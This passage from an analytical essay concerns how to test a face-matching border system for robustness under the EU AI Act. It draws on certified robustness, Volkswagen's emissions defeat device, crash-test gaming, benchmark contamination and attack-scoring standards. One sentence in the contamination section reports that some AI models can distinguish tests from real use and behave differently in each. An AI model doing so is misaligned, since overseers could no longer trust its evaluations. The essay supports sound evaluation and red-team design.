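4. Let p be the probability that the network gives this answer on a noisy copy. If p is more than one half, no change to the photograph smaller than the following radius can alter the system's answer:

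radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because 90% of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its average. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every colour value.

The noise turns one photograph into a cloud of similar ones. If an attacker changes the original slightly, the cloud shifts slightly and still mostly overlaps the old one, so the network can't give very different answers on the two. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst possible network for a given p and showed that, after a change of size d, the original answer still has a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. In the example, a change of size 0.3 leaves at least 75%. At 0.64 the guarantee falls to 50%, and another answer could win.

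Random resizing, one of the defences that Athalye and colleagues reduced to 0% accuracy, also relied on randomness. Smoothing differs because its guarantee covers every attack within the radius, including those not yet invented. Gradient masking doesn't affect the guarantee, because the proof doesn't depend on how an attacker searches.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the tester estimates it from a sample of noisy copies. Random sampling works here because the tester makes the noise and knows it follows the right distribution. If 1,000 copies all give the same answer, then by the rule of three p is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, and the radius for σ = 0.5 is about 1.37. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per photograph and allowed a 0.1% chance of error, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ, or 1.9 for σ = 0.5, even when all the copies agree.

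More noise allows a larger radius but makes photographs harder to recognise. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.25, the smoothed network of Cohen and colleagues classified 67% of photographs correctly, and 49% provably stayed correctly classified under any change smaller than 0.5. With σ = 1, it classified only 44% correctly, but 12% provably stayed correctly classified under any change smaller than 3.

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and others, 2022) used an image-generating model to remove the noise before classification, and reached correct answers that are provably safe against changes up to 0.5 for 71% of the photographs. That is a large improvement, but the other 29% still lack such an answer.

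### The limits of a certificate

A radius of 0.64 covers only small changes when they are spread over a whole photograph. It allows one colour value to change by 0.64, which is most of its range, but if all 150,528 values change equally, each can change by only 0.0017. The smallest step a stored colour value can take is about 0.004, so moving every value by one step makes a change of size 1.5, which falls outside the guarantee.

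RobustBench lets attackers move every value in an ImageNet photograph by four steps, which can add up to a size of about 6. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, no photograph can have a certificate that large. Anyone comparing a proof with an attack test therefore has to check which changes each one allowed. If one matcher has 60% certified accuracy at size 0.5 and another has 70% robust accuracy at four steps per value, the percentages don't show which is harder to fool, because they were measured against different changes.

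The kind of change matters as much as the size. Tilting a photograph by two degrees barely affects how it looks, but it moves the edges of the face and can greatly change thousands of colour values. Odd glasses completely change a small part of the picture. Neither change is likely to fall within a radius of 0.64. Researchers can prove separate guarantees for some changes, such as small rotations, but each proof covers only the changes it describes.

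A certificate also shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. Unlike a battery, smoothing can produce a radius for each new photograph in use, because the calculation doesn't require the right answer. If the man altered his photograph by a change of size 3, the matcher might wrongly report "no match" with a radius of 0.64, meaning that further changes smaller than 0.64 would not bring the match back.

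Littlewood and Strigini had a more general reservation about proofs. A proof may contain mistakes, which better tools can reduce, but even a flawless proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, not to the product in the real world. For example, the provider might certify the network and then install it behind upload software that crops every photograph. Or the border agency might run only 100 noisy copies to save time, and the system's answers would then fall short of the reliability assumed in the certificate.

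A provider can still combine proof with sampling. It could draw 1,000 visa photographs at random, pair each with a live image of the same person, and find that 800 pairs match correctly with a proven radius of at least 0.5. Because the sample is random, the provider could then infer with 95% confidence that at least about 78% of other travellers' pairs would also match correctly under every change up to that size. It would have to rely on attack tests for any larger changes that applicants could make without a visa officer noticing.

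## What happens when manufacturers know the test in advance

The rule of three assumes that the matcher is finished before the tester samples its performance. When the battery is published, the provider can read it before building the matcher. If the provider prepares the matcher for the listed photographs, it may do better on them than on the faces at the border, however well the committee chose the photographs.

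Car regulators have faced this problem for decades. They rely on type testing, which means testing a sample once, before sale, as evidence for all units of that design. This works well for a steel beam, which is as strong in a building as in a laboratory. A modern car is harder to test because a computer controls the engine and can run it differently on the road than in the laboratory.

### A driving cycle that anyone can look up

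In an emissions type test, technicians put the car on a chassis dynamometer, which lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. They run it through a fixed speed profile and measure the exhaust. The US profile, FTP-75, imitates a city trip with frequent stops. It lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles at an average of 21.2 miles per hour.

Regulators publish the profile and the other test conditions so that an independent laboratory can repeat the test fairly. But *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues) points out that a manufacturer who knows the exact conditions can change how the car behaves during the test.

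Diesel manufacturers had a reason to limit emissions only during tests. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), and cutting them can reduce fuel economy or create more soot, which wears out the soot filter. According to a New York State complaint that Contag and colleagues cite, Volkswagen's filter could last only 50,000 miles in normal use, but the standard required 120,000.

Contag and colleagues worked out from the engine software how Volkswagen's cars recognised a test:

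1. When the engine starts, the software checks the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. If they are within set ranges, which they usually are, it assumes that a test is under way and runs the car in its clean mode.
2. Once the car passes a set speed, the software tracks the time t and the distance d.
3. For each test cycle in its memory, it calculates the shortest and longest distances that a car on that cycle could have covered by time t. If d falls outside this band, the software rules out that cycle for the rest of the trip.
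4. When it has ruled out every cycle, it switches to the normal driving mode, with weaker emission controls.

Suppose the band for one cycle runs from 4 to 5 kilometres after ten minutes. A commuter who has driven 7 kilometres by then can't be on that cycle. The software had to recognise every test, but it could treat some commutes as tests, since the only effect would be that the car ran cleanly for longer than necessary.

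Volkswagen's software recognised more tests over time. Versions from 2005 and 2006 had no distance bands, those from 2007 had five, and later ones had seven, then ten. Some versions from December 2014 also checked the steering wheel, because a car on a dynamometer doesn't need to steer. For some bands, the software ruled out a test if the wheel was turned more than 20 degrees for about a second. By then, California's regulator was investigating Volkswagen. Of the 924 versions that Contag and colleagues managed to analyse, 406 contained the test-recognition code, and it was active in 333.

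Simpler methods also work. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors sold Cadillacs that ran with a richer fuel mixture, and exceeded the carbon monoxide limit, whenever the air conditioning was on, while laboratories tested cars with it off. Contag and colleagues also found that the diesel Fiat 500X used a timer, which works because emissions tests are short.

### Three cars on the road

Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads. They fitted the cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on five routes in California, covering highways, cities and hills (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014).

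On the road, the first car emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit, and the second 5 to 20 times. The third stayed at or below the limit except on the hilly route, where it emitted about ten times the limit. On the laboratory cycle, the first two emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre, against a limit of about 0.043. The first car therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. None of the cars showed a fault code, and their engines were warm on the road, so neither faults nor cold starts explain the gap.

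Three cars were enough to show that a pass on the test cycle did not guarantee low emissions elsewhere. They were far too few to estimate how a whole fleet behaves, and Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to those three. Testing on varied routes also mattered, because a single drive on a flat highway could have missed the problem. The second car averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres, yet it met the limit on flat stretches with the cruise control on.

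Both high-emitting cars were Volkswagens, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally accused the company of cheating. The Volkswagen group had sold about 590,000 affected cars in the United States, some of which emitted up to 40 times the limit, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Scientific American reported that Volkswagen admitted 11 million of its vehicles worldwide had the software.

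Other manufacturers' cars also polluted much more on the road than in the laboratory. After the Volkswagen scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models in real driving. About 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the limit, according to a University of Michigan article. Many manufacturers did not hide the software that reduced emission controls, but argued that legal exemptions allowed it, such as the one for protecting the engine.

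### Europe moves the test onto the road

The European Commission had been studying on-road tests since 2007, well before the scandal. Since September 2017, new car models have had to pass a Real Driving Emissions test on public roads as well as an improved laboratory test. The rules for the on-road test are public too. They limit conditions such as altitude gain and how hard the driver accelerates, but nobody can know the exact traffic, weather and speeds in advance. A manufacturer can prepare only by making the car meet the emissions limits across the permitted range of conditions.

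Portable equipment is less accurate than a laboratory, so the EU allowed higher emissions on the road:

highest permitted emissions on the road = conformity factor × laboratory limit

The laboratory limit for new diesel cars is 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, which gives these figures:

| New models from | Conformity factor | NOx permitted on the road |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
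| January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 mg/km |
| September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 mg/km |

In December 2018, the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission lacked the power to introduce the factors on its own, according to DieselNet's guide to the test, *EU*. The Court of Justice set that ruling aside in 2022 because the cities that had sued were not entitled to bring the case.

The EU also began testing more cars after sale. Regulation (EU) 2018/858 requires each member state to test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new ones registered the year before, with a minimum of five, according to a European Parliament summary. A country with a million new registrations would have to test only 25, but a manufacturer can't know which ones. Separate rules require approval authorities to check cars already on the road each year. Independent groups can also run officially recognised tests through accredited laboratories,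 as the European Commission's *Clean Mobility* explains.

Emissions have fallen sharply since then. The Joint Research Centre's *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023) reports road tests of 117 cars. All of the roughly 90 cars approved under the on-road rules met the on-road NOx limits, while most of the older diesels exceeded theirs, some by far. In *Detected or not?*, Yang, Rushton and Tate analysed 359,502 roadside measurements of passing cars from 2021 to 2023. NOx from the newest diesels in good working order was so low that the instruments could barely detect it.

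The on-road test probably caused much of the fall in NOx from new diesels. The 80-milligram limit dates from 2014, so it was the same for the last diesels approved without the test and the first approved with it. Earlier, NOx from new diesels had risen even as the limits became stricter (TU Dresden, 2025). But the scandal made manufacturers more cautious at around the same time as the test was introduced, so the test doesn't explain the whole fall.

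Cars that pass a test can still pollute heavily in conditions it doesn't cover. The Joint Research Centre's *European Market Surveillance of Pollutant Emissions from Internal Combustion Engine Vehicles* (2024) reports no failures in the standard laboratory and on-road tests the centre ran in 2023. But one diesel emitted fairly high levels of NOx at high altitude because its software switched off part of the emission control system. National authorities had approved this in principle.

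### The passenger's side of the car

A published test can lead manufacturers to make narrow improvements without deceiving anyone. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US group funded by insurers, crash-tests cars and publishes ratings. In 2012, it introduced a test in which only the driver's-side quarter of a car's front hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. Such crashes are dangerous because the barrier misses most of the structure designed to absorb the impact.

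Manufacturers responded by changing the structure of 97 vehicles in about four years, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a "good" rating. For IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), engineers ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs, all rated good on the driver's side. One would have earned a good rating, three "acceptable", two "marginal" and one "poor".

The vehicle rated poor was a 2015 Toyota RAV4. In the passenger-side test, the barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the cabin than in the driver-side test, and the door opened. The RAV4 and one other vehicle had visible reinforcements only on the driver's side. Two others looked the same on both sides but still performed much worse on the passenger's side, so a visual inspection would have missed the difference.

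None of this was cheating, because IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to strengthen the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. That order made sense, since every car has a driver and the passenger seat is often empty.

Seven SUVs are a small sample, but IIHS could compare the results with those from an older test, in which 40% of the car's front hits the barrier. When IIHS ran that test on the passenger's side, the RAV4 and a Honda CR-V both did about as well as on the driver's side. Countries where people drive on the left run the older test on the other side of the car, so a manufacturer selling one design worldwide has to protect both sides. Only IIHS ran the newer test, and it always hit the same side.

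Once IIHS started rating the passenger's side too, the gap closed. In the first official passenger-side tests, 10 of 13 midsize cars earned a good rating, according to Autoblog (2017). By 2023, almost every vehicle IIHS tested did well on both sides. Drivers also benefited from the original test, even though manufacturers knew exactly what it involved. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) found that drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones, after adjusting for factors such as vehicle weight.

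The same thing then happened with the back seat. Manufacturers had added better seat belts and airbags to do well in the older test, which had a dummy only in the driver's seat, but many improved only the front. In newer vehicles, belted adults in the back face a higher risk of fatal injury than those in the front, according to IIHS (2025). IIHS added a second dummy behind the driver in 2022, and about 60% of the 2025 models it tested were rated acceptable or good.

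The crash tests are probably a better guide to the border matcher than Volkswagen's fraud. If a battery tests blurred and dark photographs but not faces seen from the side, an honest provider with a limited budget will work on blur and darkness. Travellers will benefit from that, but passing the battery will be little evidence of how well the matcher handles side views.

### When the test ends up in the training data

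Machine-learning researchers have long worried about using the same test photographs for years. Even if nobody trains a network on the photographs, researchers who try hundreds of designs and keep whichever scores best may end up with one that happens to suit those particular photographs.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether years of tuning to the same photographs had inflated networks' accuracy. They built a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran dozens of existing networks on it. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking hardly changed. If tuning had caused the fall, the newest networks should have lost the most, and they didn't. The researchers attributed most of the fall to the new photographs being slightly harder, and it largely disappeared when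 they picked photographs whose labels more people had agreed on.

A public test is more reliable for comparing products than for setting a pass mark. A matcher that scores 96% on a public battery might score 85% on a new one built the same way, even if no one has done anything wrong.

Large language models made the problem worse because developers train them on web text that may include the benchmarks and their answers, which is called contamination. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote more than a thousand new problems in the style of a popular arithmetic test. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and models better at reproducing the old problems tended to lose more. The leading models lost very little, so contamination doesn't always inflate a score.

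In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, had lost its value. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives two reasons. Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Keeping the problems secret would have helped only with the training data. Some AI models can also distinguish tests from real use, so they may behave differently in the two, as Volkswagen's cars did.

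A simple formula shows how much contamination could matter for the matcher. Let a be its accuracy on new pairs of photographs, and m the share of the battery for which it has memorised the answers. Its score is then:

score = m + (1 − m) × a

If the matcher gets 90% of new pairs right and has memorised half the battery, it scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 95%. It would meet a 95% pass mark even though it fails on one new pair in ten. The provider might not know about the memorisation, because public test photographs can end up in the large image collections that companies use for training.

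### Three ways to keep a test useful

The most direct remedy is to withhold the test items. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has long tested face recognition software this way. Developers send in their software, and the institute runs it on photographs the developers never see.

A laboratory could also use a secret set to check a public one. If the matcher scores 95% on the published battery and 90% on 1,000 secret pairs of the same difficulty, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard error of the second score is about one percentage point.

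A secret test collection can become known to the provider through repeated testing. If the provider runs the matcher on its own servers and the laboratory sends it the photographs, the provider can keep copies. If the laboratory has 100,000 pairs and sends a random 5,000 for each test, a provider that kept copies would have about half the collection after 14 tests. The laboratory therefore has to run the software itself, without a connection to the provider.

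A test that uses a new random set each time also has to limit retries. A matcher with a true accuracy of 94% has about a one in ten chance of reaching a 95% pass mark on a random set of 1,000 pairs. If the provider can submit it ten times, with a new set each time, it has about a two in three chance of passing at least once.

A second remedy is to draw the test conditions at random, which is roughly how the on-road emissions test works. The standard could specify the full range of lighting, blur and camera angles in advance, and the laboratory would pick a random combination for each photograph on the day. A provider could prepare only by making the matcher work across the whole range, which is the purpose of the test. But if the range leaves out side views, random draws won't reveal a failure on them, just as repeating the driver-side crash test would not have revealed a weak passenger side.

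The third remedy is to replace the items regularly. This is difficult for a regulator because a new set can accidentally be much harder than the old one, as the rebuilt ImageNet test was. The laboratory could correct for this by running a few reference matchers on both sets. If they average 96% on the old photographs and 91% on the new ones, it could lower the pass mark by about five points. This adjustment assumes that matchers rank in much the same order on both sets, as models did on ImageNet, and that the reference matchers have not memorised the old set.

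These remedies suit Article 15(4), which covers faults and errors, better than Article 15(5), which covers attacks. They prevent a provider from memorising the answers or preparing for only a few listed conditions. But a laboratory that keeps its photographs secret may still alter them with a well-known attack package, and a provider can build a defence that stops only that package, for example by masking gradients. Random draws don't solve this either, because an attacker looks for the weakest point in the range, which a random draw will usually miss.

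A regulator could also examine the product itself. Contag and colleagues wrote a program that looks for Volkswagen's distance bands in engine software, and it took less than two minutes per version on average. Where the code is too complex to check, *Catching defeat devices*, by ICCT, the research group that commissioned the West Virginia study, offers a seven-step method for finding suspicious emission controls by testing the vehicle. Code inspection would catch a matcher that compares each photograph with a stored list of test items. It would be much less useful for detecting memorisation inside a neural network, because no line of code shows what the network has memorised.

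### Public rules and secret photographs

Withholding test items is legally difficult because a cited standard is part of EU law and, since *Public.Resource.Org*, the public has a strong claim to see it. If the standard contains the photographs, they will probably become public too.

In *Heinrich* (Case C-345/06, 2009), the Court of Justice held that an annex the EU had never published could not impose obligations on individuals. The annex listed items banned from cabin baggage, and airport staff in Vienna had stopped a passenger with tennis rackets in his bag. A provider that failed a secret test battery might argue, by analogy, that it had no way of knowing what the law required.

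The argument would be strong if the pass mark or the type of test were secret, but weaker if only the photographs were. A driving examiner doesn't have to publish the route, provided that learners can find out which skills they need. Similarly, the EU publishes the rules for the on-road emissions test but can't publish the traffic. A robustness standard could set out everything a provider needs to know to prepare:

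- the kinds of people, cameras and conditions that the photographs must represent
- how the laboratory selects or makes them, and how many it uses
- the scoring method, the pass mark and the limit on retries
- who keeps the photographs, and when they must replace them

The standard would not include the photographs. The laboratory could publish each set after retiring it, so researchers could check whether the laboratory had followed the rules. If the photographs showed real travellers, privacy law might prevent publication, and the laboratory would then have to use photographs of volunteers or give access only to approved researchers.

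A provider that fails also needs a way to challenge the result. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed that tests can be wrong, and a mislabelled pair of photographs would count against a matcher that got it right. The laboratory could show the provider the pairs its matcher failed and then stop using them. Each appeal would use up part of the secret set, but that seems acceptable when the decision keeps a product off the market.

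The harder problem is who would run a test that uses secret photographs. Under Article 43, providers assess themselves for most uses in Annex III, so they would see the photographs. A harmonised standard is a poor place to require an outside laboratory, because standards bodies generally write product standards so that a manufacturer, a customer or an independent body can each check compliance. Lawmakers could require one by changing Article 43, which JTC 21 has no power to do.

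Public authorities could instead test with secret items after sale, as car regulators do with vehicles already on the road. The provider would run the published battery before sale and get the presumption of conformity. A market surveillance authority could later test the matcher on photographs the provider had never seen, and a much lower score would be evidence against the presumption. This wouldn't require a change to Article 43, but authorities would need the photographs, the staff and a reason to test. Unlike the EU's rules for cars, the AI Act doesn't set a minimum number of tests.

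## Whether attack testing can be repeatable enough for the law

Testing the border matcher on secret photographs can reveal that its provider prepared only for the published ones, but not how the matcher copes with someone who studies it for weaknesses. To test that, a standard would have to require an adaptive attack. However, one laboratory might break the matcher while another fails to, so the provider's legal right to sell it could depend on which laboratory did the test.

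European standards for burglar-resistant doors and safes already have to make attack tests repeatable. They limit the attacker's tools or time, or count them toward a score, and let the attacker decide how to use them.

### Breaking into a door

EN 1627 sorts doors and windows into resistance classes, and EN 1630 describes the test in which a person tries to break in. Each class stands for a kind of burglar. *Testing services for burglary resistance*, from a laboratory at the Swiss university BFH, describes the RC 2 burglar as an opportunist who has little time and avoids noise, and the RC 6 burglar as someone very experienced who expects a large haul and doesn't worry about noise. The table combines the laboratory's list of tools with the times in a manufacturer's summary, Thermosash's *Resistance Classes According to DIN EN 1627-1630* (2022).

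| Class | Tools added at this class | Attack time | Total test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RC 2 | Screwdrivers, pliers, wedges, small handsaws | 3 minutes | 15 minutes |
| RC 3 | Crowbar, small hammer, hand drill | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |
| RC 4 | Heavy hammer, axe, chisels, battery drill | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| RC 5 | Power tools, including a grinder with a 125 mm disc | 15 minutes | 40 minutes |
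| RC 6 | Splitting maul, grinder with a 230 mm disc | 20 minutes | 50 minutes |

The attack time includes only the minutes when the tester is working on the door. The total time also includes rests, tool changes and pauses to decide what to try next.

Under the 2019 draft of EN 1630, CEN's *Pedestrian doorsets, windows, curtain walling, grilles and shutters*, the laboratory chooses its attack after a pre-test, in which it tries the permitted tools on every part of the door to find weak spots. The testers must know how such doors are made and how burglars currently work, and must be "mentally alert and well-motivated". The laboratory films everything. Two doors in the same class can face quite different attacks, because one may give way at the hinges and another at the lock.

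A machine would be more consistent than a human tester. EN 356, a standard for security glass, uses a machine that swings an axe, 30 times for one class and 50 for the next. But ESSA, a security industry association, points out in *Classification concepts in Burglary Standardization* (2020) that machine tests don't resemble real burglaries. A lock may pass an automated drilling test and still give way to a skilled burglar, who adjusts the drilling as the lock responds. ESSA compared more than 50 burglary standards and found that machine tests had not gained support as the basis of a standard for a complete product.

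The British committee voted against the 2021 version of EN 1630 and appealed against its ratification, according to the national foreword in BSI's *Pedestrian doorsets, windows, curtain walling, grilles and shutters* (2021). It objected that the standard left out lock attacks that British burglars use and that the tests were not repeatable enough. The European foreword, by contrast, describes the fixed tool sets as an advantage for reproducibility. Britain had to publish the standard despite these objections because its standards body is a member of CEN.

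### A price for every tool

EN 1143-1, the European standard for safes, gives the testers more freedom and scores what they do. Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014) reproduces the 2012 edition. The team studies the manufacturer's drawings, may experiment first, and then has to use the tools and methods it thinks will produce the lowest score. It makes at least one attempt to cut a small hole, big enough for a block about 125 mm across, and one to gain complete access. Each attack gets a score in resistance units:

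resistance value = (minutes of tool use × highest tool coefficient) + sum of the tools' basic values

The coefficient is higher for tools whose noise or smoke might alert someone. The basic value reflects how hard a tool is to obtain, carry and use. Suppose a team cuts the small hole in six minutes with two tools. If the higher of the two coefficients is 10 and the basic values are 5 and 12 (all invented numbers), the attack scores 6 × 10 + 5 + 12, or 77 units. For a hole of this size, grade II requires at least 50 units and grade III requires 80, so this safe can't be better than grade II.

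This formula lets teams use different attacks and still report results on one scale. But the standard's introduction acknowledges that results and their repeatability depend on the testers' skill, and a note recommends that laboratories get accredited and take part in audits and joint tests. The current edition, CEN's *Secure storage units* (2019), keeps the tool attack.

The comparison with the border matcher has limits. A burglar has to leave before someone comes, so a limit of a few minutes is somewhat realistic. According to ESSA, laboratories are also usually several times faster than burglars, because they test often, study the drawings and get several tries. The visa applicant can practise at home for months, so a three-week laboratory test may give testers far less time than he has. Someone who finds a way past the matcher can also sell the method to many applicants, whereas a burglar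 has to repeat the work at each door.

Neither standard gives a presumption of conformity under a law like the AI Act. They show that European standards bodies can agree on a standard that includes an open attack, but not that the Commission would cite such a standard.

### Scoring an attack on a chip

Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products, deals with copied attacks better. Its method, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), gives the evaluator these tasks:

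1. Search public sources for possible weaknesses and, at all but the lowest level, the product's design documents too.
2. Decide which weaknesses to test, given how likely each one is, how hard it would be to exploit and how much control it would give.
3. Write penetration tests for them, in enough detail for another evaluator to repeat the tests and get an equivalent result.
4. Run the tests, follow up anything unexpected, and record any extra tests.
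5. Where there is doubt, calculate how capable an attacker would have to be to exploit the weakness.

The evaluator may be unable to describe the search in advance, because each finding can change what to look for next. A second evaluator can therefore rerun all the recorded tests but can't repeat the search that led to them, and might never have thought of the test that succeeded.

For step 5, the evaluator scores the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment that the attack requires. The total is the attack potential. Evaluators of smartcards and similar chips score each attack twice, once for finding it and once for carrying it out. A presentation by Thiebeauld (2015) gives an example in which the attacker extracts a secret encryption key from a chip by statistical analysis:

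| Factor | Finding the attack | Points | Carrying it out | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a month | 3 | Under a day | 3 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | Critical | 6 | Public | 0 |
| Samples of the chip | Fewer than 10 | 0 | Fewer than 10 | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
| Total | | 17 | | 9 |

The evaluator adds the points for the two phases, as Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024) explains, for a total of 26. In the bands GlobalPlatform (2026) lists, a chip gets no rating if the easiest successful attack scores below 16. A score of 16 to 20 means the chip resists attackers with "Basic" potential, 21 to 24 means "Enhanced-Basic", and 25 to 30 means "Moderate". The top rating, "High", starts at 31, which Slegers presents as the limit of what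 the attacker can do.

If no easier attack exists, this chip passes an evaluation for Moderate and fails one for High. A product can therefore get a certificate even though the evaluators broke it, if the attack took enough effort. That fits Article 15 of the AI Act fairly well, since the Act requires appropriate rather than perfect resilience.

A chip's score can fall even if the chip doesn't change. If somebody publishes full instructions for an attack, later attackers no longer have to find it themselves. In the extreme case, the 17 points for finding the attack drop to zero, and the remaining 9 points are too few for any rating.

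Scoring also involves judgement. If another laboratory gave three points fewer for expertise, the total would be 23 and the chip would drop a band. Smartcard evaluators limit such disagreements with detailed guidance. *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, draws on experience of evaluations and on advice from the industry. A committee writing similar guidance for face matchers would have to decide how many points to assign when an attack requires a copy of the network or a thousand practice attempts. ESSA warns that giving points to burglars' tools is subjective, involves compromises and needs rechecking every few years. The same would probably be true of scoring attacks on face matchers, and the rechecks would have to be more frequent.

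Under Common Criteria, security evaluation specialists use prescribed tests as well as open attack. A guide by ISO/IEC (2022) to the revised framework distinguishes attack-based evaluation from specification-based evaluation, in which the evaluator carries out the activities set out in a specification for that type of product. The specification-based approach is closer to a fixed battery.

### What an EU cybersecurity certificate covers

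The EU based its first certification scheme under the Cybersecurity Act, the EUCC, on Common Criteria. The Act has three assurance levels, basic, substantial and high, and the EUCC offers the upper two. At "substantial", the evaluator checks for weaknesses that an attacker with Basic attack potential could exploit. The "high" level covers stronger attackers, from Enhanced-Basic upwards. A laboratory evaluates the product and a certification body issues the certificate, so manufacturers can't assess their own products.

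A certificate normally lasts for up to five years. If someone finds a new vulnerability, the certificate holder must analyse its effect on the product, recalculate the attack potential where necessary and report to the certification body. If the product no longer meets its certified level, the holder must propose a remedy, and the certification body can withdraw the certificate if there is none. By contrast, a matcher that passes a fixed battery keeps its pass regardless of what researchers publish later.

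Attack knowledge can go out of date before certification is complete. *Scheme Note 22* (2022), from the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security, calls for a new search of public vulnerability databases if 30 days or more pass between the evaluator's search and the final version of the certifier's report.

Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, such a certificate creates a presumption of compliance with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements only as far as it covers them, and only if the EU has published the scheme's reference in the Official Journal. The "security target", a document that lists the product's security claims, determines what a Common Criteria certificate covers. The matcher's provider might claim that the system encrypts stored templates and that only administrators can change the threshold t. A laboratory could confirm both claims without testing any altered photographs,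 so the certificate would create no presumption that the matcher resists adversarial examples.

The provider could also claim that an applicant can't evade the matcher by altering a photograph. Common Criteria lists bypassing, tampering, direct attacks, monitoring and misuse for evaluators to consider, and an altered photograph could reasonably count as bypassing. The method could therefore cover attacks on AI, but the EUCC was not designed around them. Without a points table for neural networks, each laboratory would have to devise its own way to score attacks, which would make results harder to compare.

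A dedicated scheme for AI could supply that table. ENISA drafts certification schemes, normally at the Commission's request. The EUCC took about four and a half years, from the Commission's request in July 2019 to its adoption in January 2024. At that pace, a scheme requested now would be adopted in 2031, more than three years after the high-risk rules start to apply to the border matcher.

The Cyber Resilience Act offers another route to compliance. It requires manufacturers to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and to test their security regularly. A published attack on the matcher's network might well count as such a vulnerability. But the law doesn't specify how skilled the tester must be or how long the attack should last, so the provider would still need a method for showing that the matcher resists altered photographs.

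### How much testers differ

Results can vary widely between AI testers. Cinà and colleagues got very different results from the same attack in two software libraries, and Carlini and Wagner needed a second attempt to defeat a randomised detector. But neither study compared separate teams with equal budgets, so they don't show how much the results of two qualified laboratories would usually differ.

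A simple calculation shows how much skill matters. Suppose the matcher has one serious weakness, and a team finds it within the allotted time with probability q. If two such teams work independently, the chance that they reach the same verdict is:

q² + (1 − q)²

If each team has a probability q of finding a matcher's weakness, two teams working independently agree only 58% of the time when q = 0.7 and about 90% of the time when q = 0.95. A regulator could also hire two weaker teams for each test and fail the matcher if either succeeds. A pair of teams with q = 0.7 finds the weakness 91% of the time, and two such pairs agree about 84% of the time.

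Laboratories can agree with each other and still be wrong, however. If they all train their staff on the same course, they may all miss the same weakness and report consistent results. This problem is most acute with a fixed battery, because every laboratory runs the same tests and misses any weakness those tests don't cover.

The lack of repeatability mainly affects passes. A failure leaves an altered photograph that the provider or a court can check, but another team might overturn a pass. A provider that fails therefore has little to complain about, as long as the team stayed within the agreed threat model. Competitors and the public have more reason to worry, because a provider with an equally weak matcher may have passed after being tested by a less able team.

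If providers choose and pay the laboratory that tests their product, they would have an incentive to pick one that finds fewer weaknesses, and such laboratories may attract more customers. Joint tests, in which several laboratories attack the same product, would help to reveal which ones find fewer. A public authority could also assign the laboratory, but the standard probably couldn't require that.

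Automated attackers could reduce the differences between teams. A standard could name one AI agent, fix its version, instructions and computing budget, and have every laboratory run it several times. Unlike a list of attacks, the agent would adapt to the matcher being tested. But the provider could run the same agent beforehand and train the matcher until the agent failed, much as it could with a published battery. The agent's maker might also withdraw it. Such an agent would be useful as a minimum test, with human testers able to try attacks it missed.

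### A clause for the border matcher

The European standard EN 17640 already comes close to what a robustness standard would need. The standard, which iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* reproduces in part, describes security evaluations with a fixed amount of time and work. It specifies the competence an evaluator needs for each task and includes a method for calculating attack potential. Whoever runs a certification scheme can set the number of days for particular tasks. The standard can't be used alone, because each scheme has to add requirements for its own type of product.

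For the matcher, those requirements might look like this, with illustrative numbers:

1. **Team:** three testers from an independent laboratory. Beforehand, they must break at least nine of ten practice matchers with weaknesses that the organisers have planted.
2. **Access:** a full copy of the matcher, the upload software and the technical documents.
3. **Permitted changes:** any alteration to the uploaded photograph that visa officers overlooked in a trial.
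4. **Budget:** 15 working days and 1,000 hours on a graphics processor.
5. **Target:** 500 photographs that the provider has not seen, each paired with a live image of the same person. The matcher recognises all 500 pairs before the attack.
6. **Pass mark:** the matcher fails if the team hides more than 25 of the 500 faces. Faces that a published attack package hides also count.
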